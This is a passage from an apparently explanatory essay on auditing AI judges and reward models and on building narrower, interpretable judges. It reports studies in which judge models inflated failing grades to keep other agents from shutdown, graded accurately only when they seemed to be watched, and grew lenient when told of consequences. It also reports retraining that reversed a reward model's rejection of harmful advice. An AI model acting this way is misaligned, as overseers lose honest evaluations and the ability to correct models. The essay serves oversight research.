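The angles and gaps in the table imply that the final activations have a length of about 145, while w has a length of about 1. After training, both kinds of advice are close to 90° from w, where each degree changes the score by about 2.5 points. All three kinds of training brought sound and harmful advice much closer together, but only training on the harmful data reversed their order. An auditor who compared the reward direction before and after training would have found almost no difference.

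A standard benchmark would also have given little warning. The Llama-based model's overall score on *RewardBench 2* (2025) fell from 83.8% to about 79%, which was still higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9%.

The reversal did not extend to the benchmark's safety questions, where accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points. On broad questions, such as what to do when bored, the retrained models preferred the harmful answer in 17% and 37% of pairs. Both reward models came from the same developer, and most versions were trained only once. The experiment doesn't separate what the models inherited from what they learned in their original reward training, which used 26 million pairs. It does show that a reward model's judgements on different subjects are closely connected inside the network, and that retraining on 1,000 pairs can undo part of the original training.

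### Values that come from the base model

Researchers have traced inherited values more directly. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used reward models to score every one-token answer, and found that the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how the models' rankings differed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues tried to identify these differences using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. These were agency, which covers individual goals (with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships (with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship").

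The team tested ten open reward models, six based on Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. It used 54 wordings of a question about the best or worst thing in the world and compared how each model ranked the words as answers. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The models were therefore responding to what the words meant as answers, rather than scoring some words higher regardless of the question.

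The difference had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the gap between the two averages was about 0.4 times the typical spread within each group. If the data follow a bell curve, a random value from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time at a d of 0.4. The difference is easier to see in the ten highest-scoring tokens, which on average included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

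To find the source, the researchers examined the assistants that these reward models were built from. A small Llama assistant assigned relatively higher probabilities to agency words, and a small Gemma assistant did the same for communion words. Versions of both models from before any instruction training showed the same pattern, so it goes back at least to pretraining on general text.

The researchers also treated the difference between two assistants as if it were a reward model. If reinforcement learning turned one language model into another, the reward that produced the change would be, up to a constant for each prompt, proportional to ln(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give to an answer. This ratio can be huge for nonsense tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

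score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.10 and Llama gives it 0.40. The score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. A nonsense token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger ratio, but its score is close to zero.

"Freedom" had the highest score for turning a small Gemma assistant into a small Llama one, among the roughly 85,500 tokens the two models share. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights, and the gap generally grew with model size.

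Published reward models differ in both training data and base model, so the team also trained its own. It trained one from a Llama model with 3 billion weights and one from a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same data and settings for both. The table includes two related comparisons.

| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | What happened to the gap in values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrowed in the first third of training, then stayed |
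| Llama and Gemma | 106,000, from another source | Mostly closed |
| Llama and Qwen | 106,000 | Persisted |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another group to keep their ability to write text | More than 630,000 | Still large |

Preference data can therefore weaken an inherited value, but how much is needed depends on the base model and perhaps on the training method. The models in the last row keep the assistant's word-predicting layer, and a penalty in training discourages changes that would damage their writing. This penalty might preserve the assistant's values as well as its writing ability. Christian and colleagues do not identify the cause, because these models also differ from the others in their data. If the penalty is the cause, a method meant to help reward models generalise would also make them keep more of the inherited values that an auditor has to check.

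A preference for freedom over love isn't a hidden goal, because it doesn't obviously favour any result beyond the score, and some people would share it. The experiment also used one-word answers, so it doesn't show how much these values affect scores for ordinary paragraphs. The important point for an audit is how the preference arose. Both reward models learned from identical pairs, so an auditor could read every pair and every line of the training code without finding out why the models differ.

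Another inherited tendency is closer to the earlier example of a judge that favours its own model family. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model, or of related models, slightly higher than other reward models do. The tendency remained when the analysis grouped the reward models by the source of their training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models systematically reward or penalise text according to how closely its style resembles that of particular language models.

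Fein and colleagues tried to remove several biases from five reward models. For each bias, they collected answers with and without the relevant property, took the difference between the two groups' average final activations, and removed that direction from every final activation. This substantially reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. It did not work well for model style or flattery, which seem to depend on more than one direction. A judge may prefer answers from its own model family only because the phrasing is familiar, and the earlier test of rewording every answer would help to check this. If a judge does identify the author, an auditor probably can't isolate how it does so as a single feature.

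### Leniency when a verdict has consequences

A general assistant also learns how to respond to situations such as a user in distress or a request that could hurt somebody. A judge built from it could apply these responses to grading. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when they learn what will happen to the model they are grading.

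The researchers assembled 1,520 fixed responses from three benchmarks. The responses included safe answers, subtly harmful ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. Three prompted assistants labelled each response safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgements. The baseline system prompt only called the judge a helpful AI assistant. The other three prompts each added a short notice: that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be permanently removed from service, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

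The effect was usually largest for subtly harmful answers, where the right verdict is least obvious. The table shows how often each judge labelled such answers unsafe on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

| Judge | No notice | Retraining | Removal | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

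Every notice made every judge more lenient on these answers. The 9.8-point fall that Gupta and colleagues highlight came from the notice about wide release, not from a threat to the model. They had expected that notice to make judges stricter, because approving an unsafe model would then affect millions of people. They suggest that training has given assistants a general tendency to avoid conflict in high-stakes evaluations.

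Other explanations fit equally well. A judge that favoured the model under evaluation would be lenient in all three cases, because a good score would save the model from retraining or removal, or win it a wider release. The extra text might also change the verdicts regardless of its content. The experiment had no condition with a neutral notice of similar length, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

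The average effect was also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across HarmBench and a second safety benchmark, WildGuard, but their detailed results average only 0.3 to 2.6 points, still towards leniency for every judge and notice. The share of responses labelled unsafe fell in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, notice, benchmark and type of response, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. On general questions from the third benchmark, MT-Bench, judges more often labelled refusals unsafe after a notice, by up to 11 points for the two larger judges.

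DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The researchers searched this reasoning for signs that the notice had influenced the verdict and found none in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But the search only matched words and phrases, so it could have missed a less direct mention. Its list also included "consequence" and "production", which a judge of dangerous chemistry answers would probably sometimes use for unrelated reasons. Finding no matches at all is therefore surprising, and somebody should check the search before relying on the result.

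### Inflated scores for agents facing shutdown

A related experiment gave judges a stronger reason to be lenient, because an honest evaluation would get the AI agent they were judging shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, published in 2026 by a group led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, studied eight leading models in this situation. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, describes two grading tasks in detail.

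In one task, the judge scored 20 of the other agent's answers, and company policy required shutting down any agent whose average fell below a threshold. In the other, it graded the agent's finances from A to C, and a C meant shutdown. The researchers designed both tasks so that an accurate grade was always a failing one. The judge had no instruction to protect the other agent, but it did have a record of their past games, which described the other agent as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative.

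The researchers measured how often the judge raised a failing grade to a passing one when the policy mentioned shutdown, then subtracted how often it did so when the policy didn't. If a judge raised the grade in 30 of 100 runs with the shutdown rule and 10 of 100 without it, the result would be 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes ordinary grading errors, which occur in both conditions.

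All eight models protected other agents in some way, and did so more when the other agent had been cooperative. The rate of up to 99% in the paper's abstract covers every behaviour it studied, not just score inflation. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning contained elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers correct, and the observation that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. An overseer who read this reasoning would have caught the inflation. Some models also graded accurately when they appeared to be monitored and more generously when they didn't, which is a problem for any behavioural audit that the judge can recognise. Claude Haiku 4.5, in contrast, openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown.

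Song told Kahn that the team doesn't know why the models behave this way. They might be playing a role, copying patterns from their training data, applying too broadly what they had learned about avoiding harm, or acting on a genuine motive to preserve other models. The behaviour also varies between models. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models on shutdown decisions and found that some overrode the rules, some refused the task and some complied fully. What a judge inherits may therefore depend heavily on which assistant its developers chose.

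Another team later repeated the experiments on five of the eight models, with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When Song's group reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged code, the results had changed too, possibly because Google had updated the model. An audit of a judge that runs on another company's servers can therefore become outdated even if the auditor changes nothing.

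The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the judges were about as lenient towards the human as towards the AI. This is evidence against the idea that the models are loyal to other AI systems in particular. A broad reluctance to cause harm would explain both results, and helpful assistants might well learn it in training. That reluctance would still be a serious flaw in a judge, because an accurate low score harms somebody's interests.

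In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 to 397 billion weights, smaller models generally protected other agents more, though unevenly. These results combine score inflation with other protective behaviour, so they don't show how much inflation alone depends on size. The smallest model also often failed to read its record of past games until the team added a reminder. Many reward models are built from assistants at the smaller end of this range, so the trend matters in practice if it holds for grading.

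The team also followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of protective behaviour was 16.3 after supervised training, 17.5 after preference training and 15.1 in the final assistant. So preference training, which is similar to what turns an assistant into a reward model, changed the form of the behaviour more than its overall rate. This is only one model, and it remained an assistant throughout.

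### Whether an auditor can ignore unused abilities

A defender of scoring models can reply that a judge's inherited abilities matter only if they affect its scores. A reward model may know how to plan a holiday, but if that knowledge never affects a score, an auditor doesn't have to explain it. This is why coverage counts only computation that affects the output. Every experiment on leniency also had to tell the judge the stakes, through a system prompt or a policy document. A reward model with a fixed template receives only a prompt and an answer, and nobody tells it what its scores will be used for.

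This reply doesn't apply to inherited values, because they change scores on ordinary inputs. For example, a bias towards the judge's own model family affects every comparison between that family and another, so an audit has to explain that bias even by the defender's standard.

The reply is more convincing for dispositions, but the text being graded may itself contain information about consequences. A judge that monitors AI agents reads records of their work. If an agent has opened a policy document like the one in Song's experiments, the record will contain the rule about shutdown. A user can write that their job depends on an answer passing review. A model in training might also come to mention such consequences more often if doing so raises its score.

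The text can also reveal something about its author without stating it. The preference for related models shows that some reward models respond to such cues. Human writing contains them too. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models and reports biases against African American Language. A disposition towards a group could therefore affect scores even if the input contains no name or policy.

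A high coverage figure wouldn't settle the dispute. Suppose a judge's ordinary scores have a variance of 1, and the judge adds 2 points whenever the text reveals that a low score would lead to a shutdown. If one input in a thousand reveals this, the disposition adds only about 0.004 to the variance. An auditor who missed it could still report coverage of 99.6%.

Later training can also turn an unused ability into an active one. Puri and Prakash reversed a reward model's preferences on seven subjects by training it on 1,000 pairs from another subject, and developers often update judges with far more data than that. An auditor who sets an ability aside because it doesn't affect today's scores can't be sure that it won't affect the next version's. The developer would have to repeat at least part of the audit after every update.

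The defender still has a practical advantage, because a suspected disposition is easy to test in a reward model. An auditor can add the same sentence about retraining to thousands of answers and measure how the scores change. The auditor could also look inside the network for a feature that represents consequences for the author, activate it artificially at an early layer, and see whether the score changes. This second test would cover many wordings at once, but only for dispositions the auditor has thought of.

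The judge's inputs therefore determine how much of what it kept from the assistant an audit has to cover. If the judge filters a finished dataset, the auditor can ignore any disposition that none of the texts triggers. But a judge that monitors agents may read descriptions of its own role, so the auditor would also have to explain its unused abilities or have the developers remove them.

### The missing test on reward models

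None of these experiments on leniency used a scalar reward model. Gupta and colleagues used prompted assistants that wrote their verdicts, and the studies of agents facing shutdown used general agents with tools. The evidence on inherited values does come from reward models. It shows that reward training can leave some of a base model's values in place, but whether it also leaves dispositions like leniency is unknown.

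Either result is plausible. Preference pairs rarely mention what will happen to the author of an answer, so training on them would probably do little to remove the model's existing response to that information. But an assistant's leniency may depend on the layers that produce its words, or on instructions to act as an assistant, in which case a new last layer might not pick up the relevant signal.

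An inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers could take an assistant and a reward model built from it, and give both models the 1,520 responses that Gupta and colleagues assembled. They would add a sentence about consequences to the user's prompt in one condition and to the answer in another, with a neutral sentence of the same length as a control. For the reward model, they would need to measure the gaps between the scores of safe and unsafe answers, because only those gaps affect training. A sentence in the prompt that raised every answer's score by the same amount would leave training unchanged, but the same increase from a sentence in just one answer would favor that answer.

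Patching could then show whether the reward model uses the same internal components as the assistant. After that, researchers could train a second model on the reward model's scores and check whether it learns to mention consequences. Puri and Prakash didn't do this with their altered reward models either.

If leniency disappeared in reward models, auditors could concentrate on inherited values, which they can study with ordinary inputs. If it persisted, a fixed template would offer little protection, and auditors would also have to test reward models in the situations that people now use to test agents.

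## Building a judge that is narrow inside as well as outside

An auditor wouldn't have to look for an assistant's values and dispositions in a judge that never acquired them. Developers could try to build such a judge by training a new network only to grade, cutting down a general model, or training a new network to copy a general model's grading. They could also keep the general model and make it compute its score from features that people can read.

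### Training only on the task

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied when a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. Their test task is to compute parities, where the parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input has task bits, which carry the data, and control bits, which select one or more subtasks. Each subtask is to compute the parity of a fixed group of task bits, and the network must learn from examples which bits belong to each group.

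Suppose subtask A uses task bits 1, 4 and 5, subtask B uses bits 2, 3 and 6, and an input has the task bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0. The last two bits don't affect either subtask.

| Control bits switched on | Values that count | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

The main experiment had 64 task bits and four simple subtasks, each using four of the bits. The composite task switched on all four subtasks, so its answer depended on 16 bits. When the training data included the simple subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, and most of those needed only about 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it.

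The composite task is hard to learn alone because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still can't predict the answer better than chance, so it gets no signal that it is getting closer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the simple subtasks only has to combine their four answers. In the example above, A gives 0 and B gives 1, and the composite answer is the parity of those two numbers.

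Grading may have a similar structure. Judging a proof requires algebra, logic and reading, but a preference pair shows only which of two proofs is better. A judge trained only on such pairs might never learn the component skills. However, the networks in the experiment needed only four related subtasks, not general knowledge. If developers knew which component skills a kind of grading requires, they might be able to train a judge on only those skills.

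Michaud and colleagues caution that their task is "fairly contrived" and that nobody knows how strong the effect is in real tasks. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, don't need to train them on a broad collection of text, and the collision-avoidance networks for aircraft also learned from narrow data. But a judge of open-ended writing has to understand language and much of what people write about, and nobody has a short list of the skills this involves.

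### Cutting down a general model

Developers could instead train a general model and then prune it, deleting the parts that grading doesn't need. Those parts are hard to separate out because a skill can use many neurons, and each of those neurons can also serve other skills. Ordinary training allows this overlap because it rewards correct answers however the network arranges its computation.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks, then tried to keep the composite task of one family and remove that of the other. They measured how much the loss on the wanted task changed when they removed each neuron, and deleted the neurons with the smallest effect first. Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly, but a little retraining restored it. They could often restore some of the unwanted skill too. The overlap between the two skills varied between training runs.

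A sparsity penalty separated them better. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted task while adding this cost to the loss:

penalty = λ × (sum over all neurons of the length of each neuron's weight vector)

A neuron with weights 3 and 4 has a length of 5. The penalty pulls each neuron's length toward zero equally hard whether its weights are small or large, so neurons that don't help with the wanted task shrink to zero. After this step, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one.

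The results for language models are less reassuring. The researchers compared three ways to make a small model that predicts Python code. They pruned and retrained Llama 3.2 1B, trained new networks from scratch, and trained new networks to imitate a larger model's output probabilities (distillation). For a given size and amount of data, pruning gave the best predictions. Here the sparsity penalty was less efficient than simply pruning and retraining.

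After retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as choosing which parts to prune, so the method found no separate set of "Python neurons" to keep. The researchers also didn't measure what the pruned models could still do outside Python. Pruning is efficient because it reuses the general model's computation, and some of that computation may be what an auditor wanted to remove. An auditor therefore can't assume that a smaller network has fewer dispositions, even though it has fewer weights to examine.

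Removing whole layers suits a judge better than an agent. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several assistants, then retrained them on the complete models' answers. A Llama model kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write a solution.

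Removing layers harmed arithmetic as well as writing. The researchers tested models on short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where only the first token of the answer counted. Removing a single layer near the middle of the Llama model substantially lowered its accuracy. A judge also works with given answers, which might limit the loss, but a judge shortened in this way might still recognise a polite answer and miss an error in a calculation.

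### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

Distillation into a fresh network carries over only what the teacher's outputs reveal. To test how much this matters, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and an identical one on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until almost no difference remained.

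The bilingual model's weights still contained much of what it needed for Korean, although an auditor who compared the two models' outputs would have concluded that it had lost the language. When the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A fresh network trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

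Developers rarely have a second model that lacks exactly the unwanted ability. They can approximate one by unlearning, which trains a model to perform badly or give uninformative outputs on a chosen subject. Unlearning alone is easy to reverse, but Lee and colleagues found that distilling the result into a fresh network made it much more durable. Because full distillation is expensive, they also developed a cheaper method, which partly damages the network and then repairs it by distillation:

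damaged weights = (1 − α) × weights after unlearning + α × β × random noise

β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, the network is unchanged, and if α and β are both 1, it is a fresh network. A larger α makes the ability harder to recover, but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. On Gemma 2 2B, where the goal was to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. The team attributes this loss to the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original training data.

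Distilling a judge should help most to remove dispositions that ordinary inputs never trigger. If the teacher's leniency towards a threatened model never affects a score in the distillation data, the student has no examples of it to copy. But inherited values do affect ordinary scores, so a student that accurately reproduces the teacher's scores will also reproduce the teacher's preference for its own model family.

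The method is also harder to apply to scores. Lee and colleagues trained their student models on probabilities for every token, whereas a reward model gives only one number per answer. An untrained network would have to learn to process language from that much weaker signal. Starting from a trained language model would avoid this problem, but the judge would then start with whatever that model had learned.

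Unlearning also requires developers to specify what they want to remove, so it can't target a hidden goal that nobody has identified. It is more useful for known dispositions, and the relearning test would help an auditor check the result. If a developer claims to have removed a judge's leniency, the auditor could train a copy of the judge on a few lenient examples and compare how quickly it becomes lenient with how quickly a judge that was never lenient does.

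### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also filter the base model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. About 92% of the documents passed a keyword check, and in one version of the filter a small classifier reviewed some of the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

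The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Existing methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated text also undid one of those methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

However, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This is a serious limitation for a judge, because the text it grades can also contain knowledge the judge lacks, such as a rule about shutdown in an agent's record.

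Filtering by subject might also leave the disposition in place. If judges are lenient towards agents facing shutdown because of a general reluctance to harm others, they could have learned that reluctance from text about almost anything. Filtering is better at removing facts, but a judge often needs those facts, for example to tell a harmful biology answer from a safe one.

### Making the score depend on readable features

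The design in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, called SARM, leaves a general model in place but controls what can reach the score. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They ran a Llama 3 model on 50 million passages of web text and trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from its middle layer, taken at the last token of each sentence. For the 8-billion-weight model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and at most 192 can be active at once.
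2. They discarded every layer above the middle one and attached the part of the autoencoder that converts an activation into feature strengths.
3. They gave each feature a weight and made the score the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. They then trained these weights and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs, while keeping the autoencoder fixed.
4. They had GPT-4o label the features by reading texts that activated them.

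SARM computes its score only from its features, so an auditor can list every contribution to a score, and there are never more than 192. With an ordinary reward model, a sparse autoencoder explains only part of the final activation, and the rest can still affect the score.

With this design, the judge was still at least as accurate as most of its competitors on the RewardBench 2 test. The table shows overall scores alongside scores in two of the test's six categories.

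| Judge | Weights (billions) | Overall | Factuality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, from an 8-billion-weight model | 4.3 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4.1, a prompted assistant | Not published | 72.3 | 82.9 | 73.4 |
| Tulu 3 reward model | 70 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-Reward | 7.5 | 71.8 | 69.7 | 94.1 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 76.6 |
| SARM, from a 3-billion-weight model | 2.0 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 82.4 |

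SARM leads mainly because it recognises answers that stay on topic. It is well behind the largest judges on factuality, which depends more on knowledge. The comparison also dates from 2025, and the Llama-based reward model that Puri and Prakash started from scored 83.8%.

The smaller SARM scored almost as well with half of its layers as with all of them. A version that kept only the first quarter scored 36.2 overall, compared with 62.5 for one that kept half and 62.9 for one that kept them all. If the same holds for other judges, developers could discard half of the network with little loss in score, and an auditor would have that much less to explain.

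The other half is still opaque. An auditor can see that a feature raised the score, but not how 4 billion weights determined that the feature applied. Preference training also changed those weights after the autoencoder had learned its features, so a feature may no longer respond to the same property.

The labels help only partly. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" is active on the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." This feature has a positive weight, so it may partly reward polite closing lines. The researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees the features will match human concepts.

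A property that the dictionary misses could also affect the score through a feature meant for something else. For example, if no feature represents one company's products, the retrained layers could slightly strengthen a feature for helpful advice whenever those products appear, and the auditor would see only a little extra credit for helpfulness. One of the researchers' tests suggests this is possible. When they replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the judge still scored 68.4, more than ArmoRM. The network could therefore pass on most of the information it needed for grading without readable features.

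An auditor who finds a harmful feature can easily correct it. The researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, which clearly raised the scores of preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed the others. Setting a feature's weight to zero would remove its influence completely, although retraining the judge could bring the behaviour back through another feature.

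### A small scorer on an unchanged model

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) left the language model's weights unchanged. For each kind of grading, they used an existing sparse autoencoder to find 128 features that were active more often on good answers and 128 that were active more often on bad ones. They took the dot product of the model's activation with the direction of each of these 256 features, and trained a small neural network to turn the results into a score. They trained less than 1% as many weights as developers usually do.

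Leaving the model unchanged would help an auditor, who could study it once and reuse the findings for every small scorer built on it. But SparseRM's score is harder to interpret than SARM's, because the small network can combine the 256 numbers in complicated ways. Each number is also a dot product rather than a feature's strength, so other features that point partly in the same direction affect it.

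The researchers' own comparison raises doubts about how much the chosen features matter. The table shows the small network's accuracy on three sets of preference pairs when it received different inputs from the same layer of Gemma 2 9B.

| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial requests | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
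| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions worked nearly as well as the selected ones, and on safety they worked slightly better than the feature strengths. A few hundred measurements along almost any directions evidently retain most of the information needed for these tests. So the scorer's accuracy is not evidence that it grades answers by the properties named in the feature labels.

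Liu and colleagues found that the selected directions worked better than the whole activation when each scorer filtered training data for another model, although the whole activation was slightly more accurate on the preference pairs. On safety, models trained on the filtered data made the right choice 79.9% of the time with the selected directions and 78.7% with the whole activation. The difference is small, but it suggests that limiting a judge's inputs can make it more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

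### Networks with very few connections

SARM and SparseRM make the last step of grading easier to examine. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network readable. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

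The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each requiring a choice between two possible continuations, much as a judge chooses between two answers. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a limit. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The complete circuit has nine connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network,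 so an auditor could plausibly find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Understanding another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model would then miss that it was inside a nested list. The model did fail this way, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An auditor hopes to find a judge's errors the same way, by studying how the judge works before anyone encounters the inputs that cause them.

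However, most of a sparse network remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and had a language model write a rule for where each one mattered. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and they didn't count rules that applied to more than half of the text. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it where the rule applies recovers 0.0008, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect and passes their 75% threshold.

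On new text, rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and about 10% in another, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Even a rule that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it does. Sparse training therefore makes a network much easier to read, but most of its nonzero weights still lack a short explanation.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, in which most weights are set to zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They suggest training a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one on a narrow but important range of inputs. The work a judge grades could be such a range, but if that work is varied, the sparse model would still need to be very large.

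### A broad model without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a judge that would be narrow in a different sense. This "Scientist AI" would know a great deal about the world but have no goals and take no actions. It would therefore have the representations a judge can inherit, but not the values or the dispositions to act. It would use Bayesian inference, which weighs competing explanations by how well they fit the evidence. As a guardrail for an agent, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

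The estimate depends on how the guardrail handles uncertainty. Suppose three explanations of a situation have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probability that an action causes harm is 0.01 under the first, 0.05 under the second and 0.6 under the third. Weighting each estimate of harm by the probability of its explanation gives an average of 0.077, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action. A cautious guardrail that used the worst plausible explanation would estimate 0.6 and block it.

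*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) compared guardrails of both kinds in a toy environment where the agent could die. Averaging prevented every death at a low threshold, but the agent often died at higher ones. The most cautious settings tended to overestimate the danger and blocked too much. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks add up. An agent that takes 20 separate risks of just under 10% each has almost an 88% chance of coming to harm.

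A Scientist AI could also be asked questions that have no meaningful answer. The probability of harm given some situation is undefined if the situation has zero probability, and the estimate may be unreliable if the situation's probability is close to zero. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting such questions, especially where harm is possible. This might block many harmless actions by an agent doing very unusual work.

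*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It argues from its theorems that a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, but the paper argues that developers could then use the trusted guardrail for the work and wouldn't need the untrusted agent. In one case in the proposal, a Scientist AI suggests experiments and a more powerful one checks their safety. The paper questions why a trustworthy system would need this check.

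An estimator that rates plans well may not be good at finding them, because it might have to rate an enormous number of candidates. An agent could propose a few good ones for the estimator to check. A second check can also catch mistakes by a system that has no hidden goal.

The harder problem for an auditor is confirming that a finished model has no goals. A Scientist AI would return one number, like a reward model, but its network would contain at least as much knowledge as an agent's. If the training method guaranteed that the model only estimated probabilities, the auditor could rely on that guarantee. Otherwise, the auditor would have to search a very large network for a hidden goal, which is the difficulty a narrow judge was supposed to avoid.

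### How able an auditable judge can be

A judge simple enough to audit thoroughly may not be able to grade frontier work. Smaller reward models are also easier to over-optimise, so replacing a large judge with a small, readable one reduces the risk of a hidden goal but increases the risk of ordinary error.

How severe this trade-off is depends partly on what general intelligence consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a general model is mostly a collection of separate skills, developers should eventually be able to extract the ones needed for grading. If its ability comes from a single algorithm, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be difficult to build. Their pruning results don't settle the question, because skills could be separate in principle and still share neurons.

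Developers could use a large judge to grade everything and several small ones, each built for a single property such as factual accuracy in one field, to grade the parts they could handle. An auditor would examine the small judges closely and investigate wherever the large one consistently disagreed with them. This could expose a large judge that favoured one company's products, since the bias would probably also affect questions easy enough for the small judges to grade. The small judges would need different base models from the large one, because judges built on the same base model might inherit the same values and make the same mistakes.

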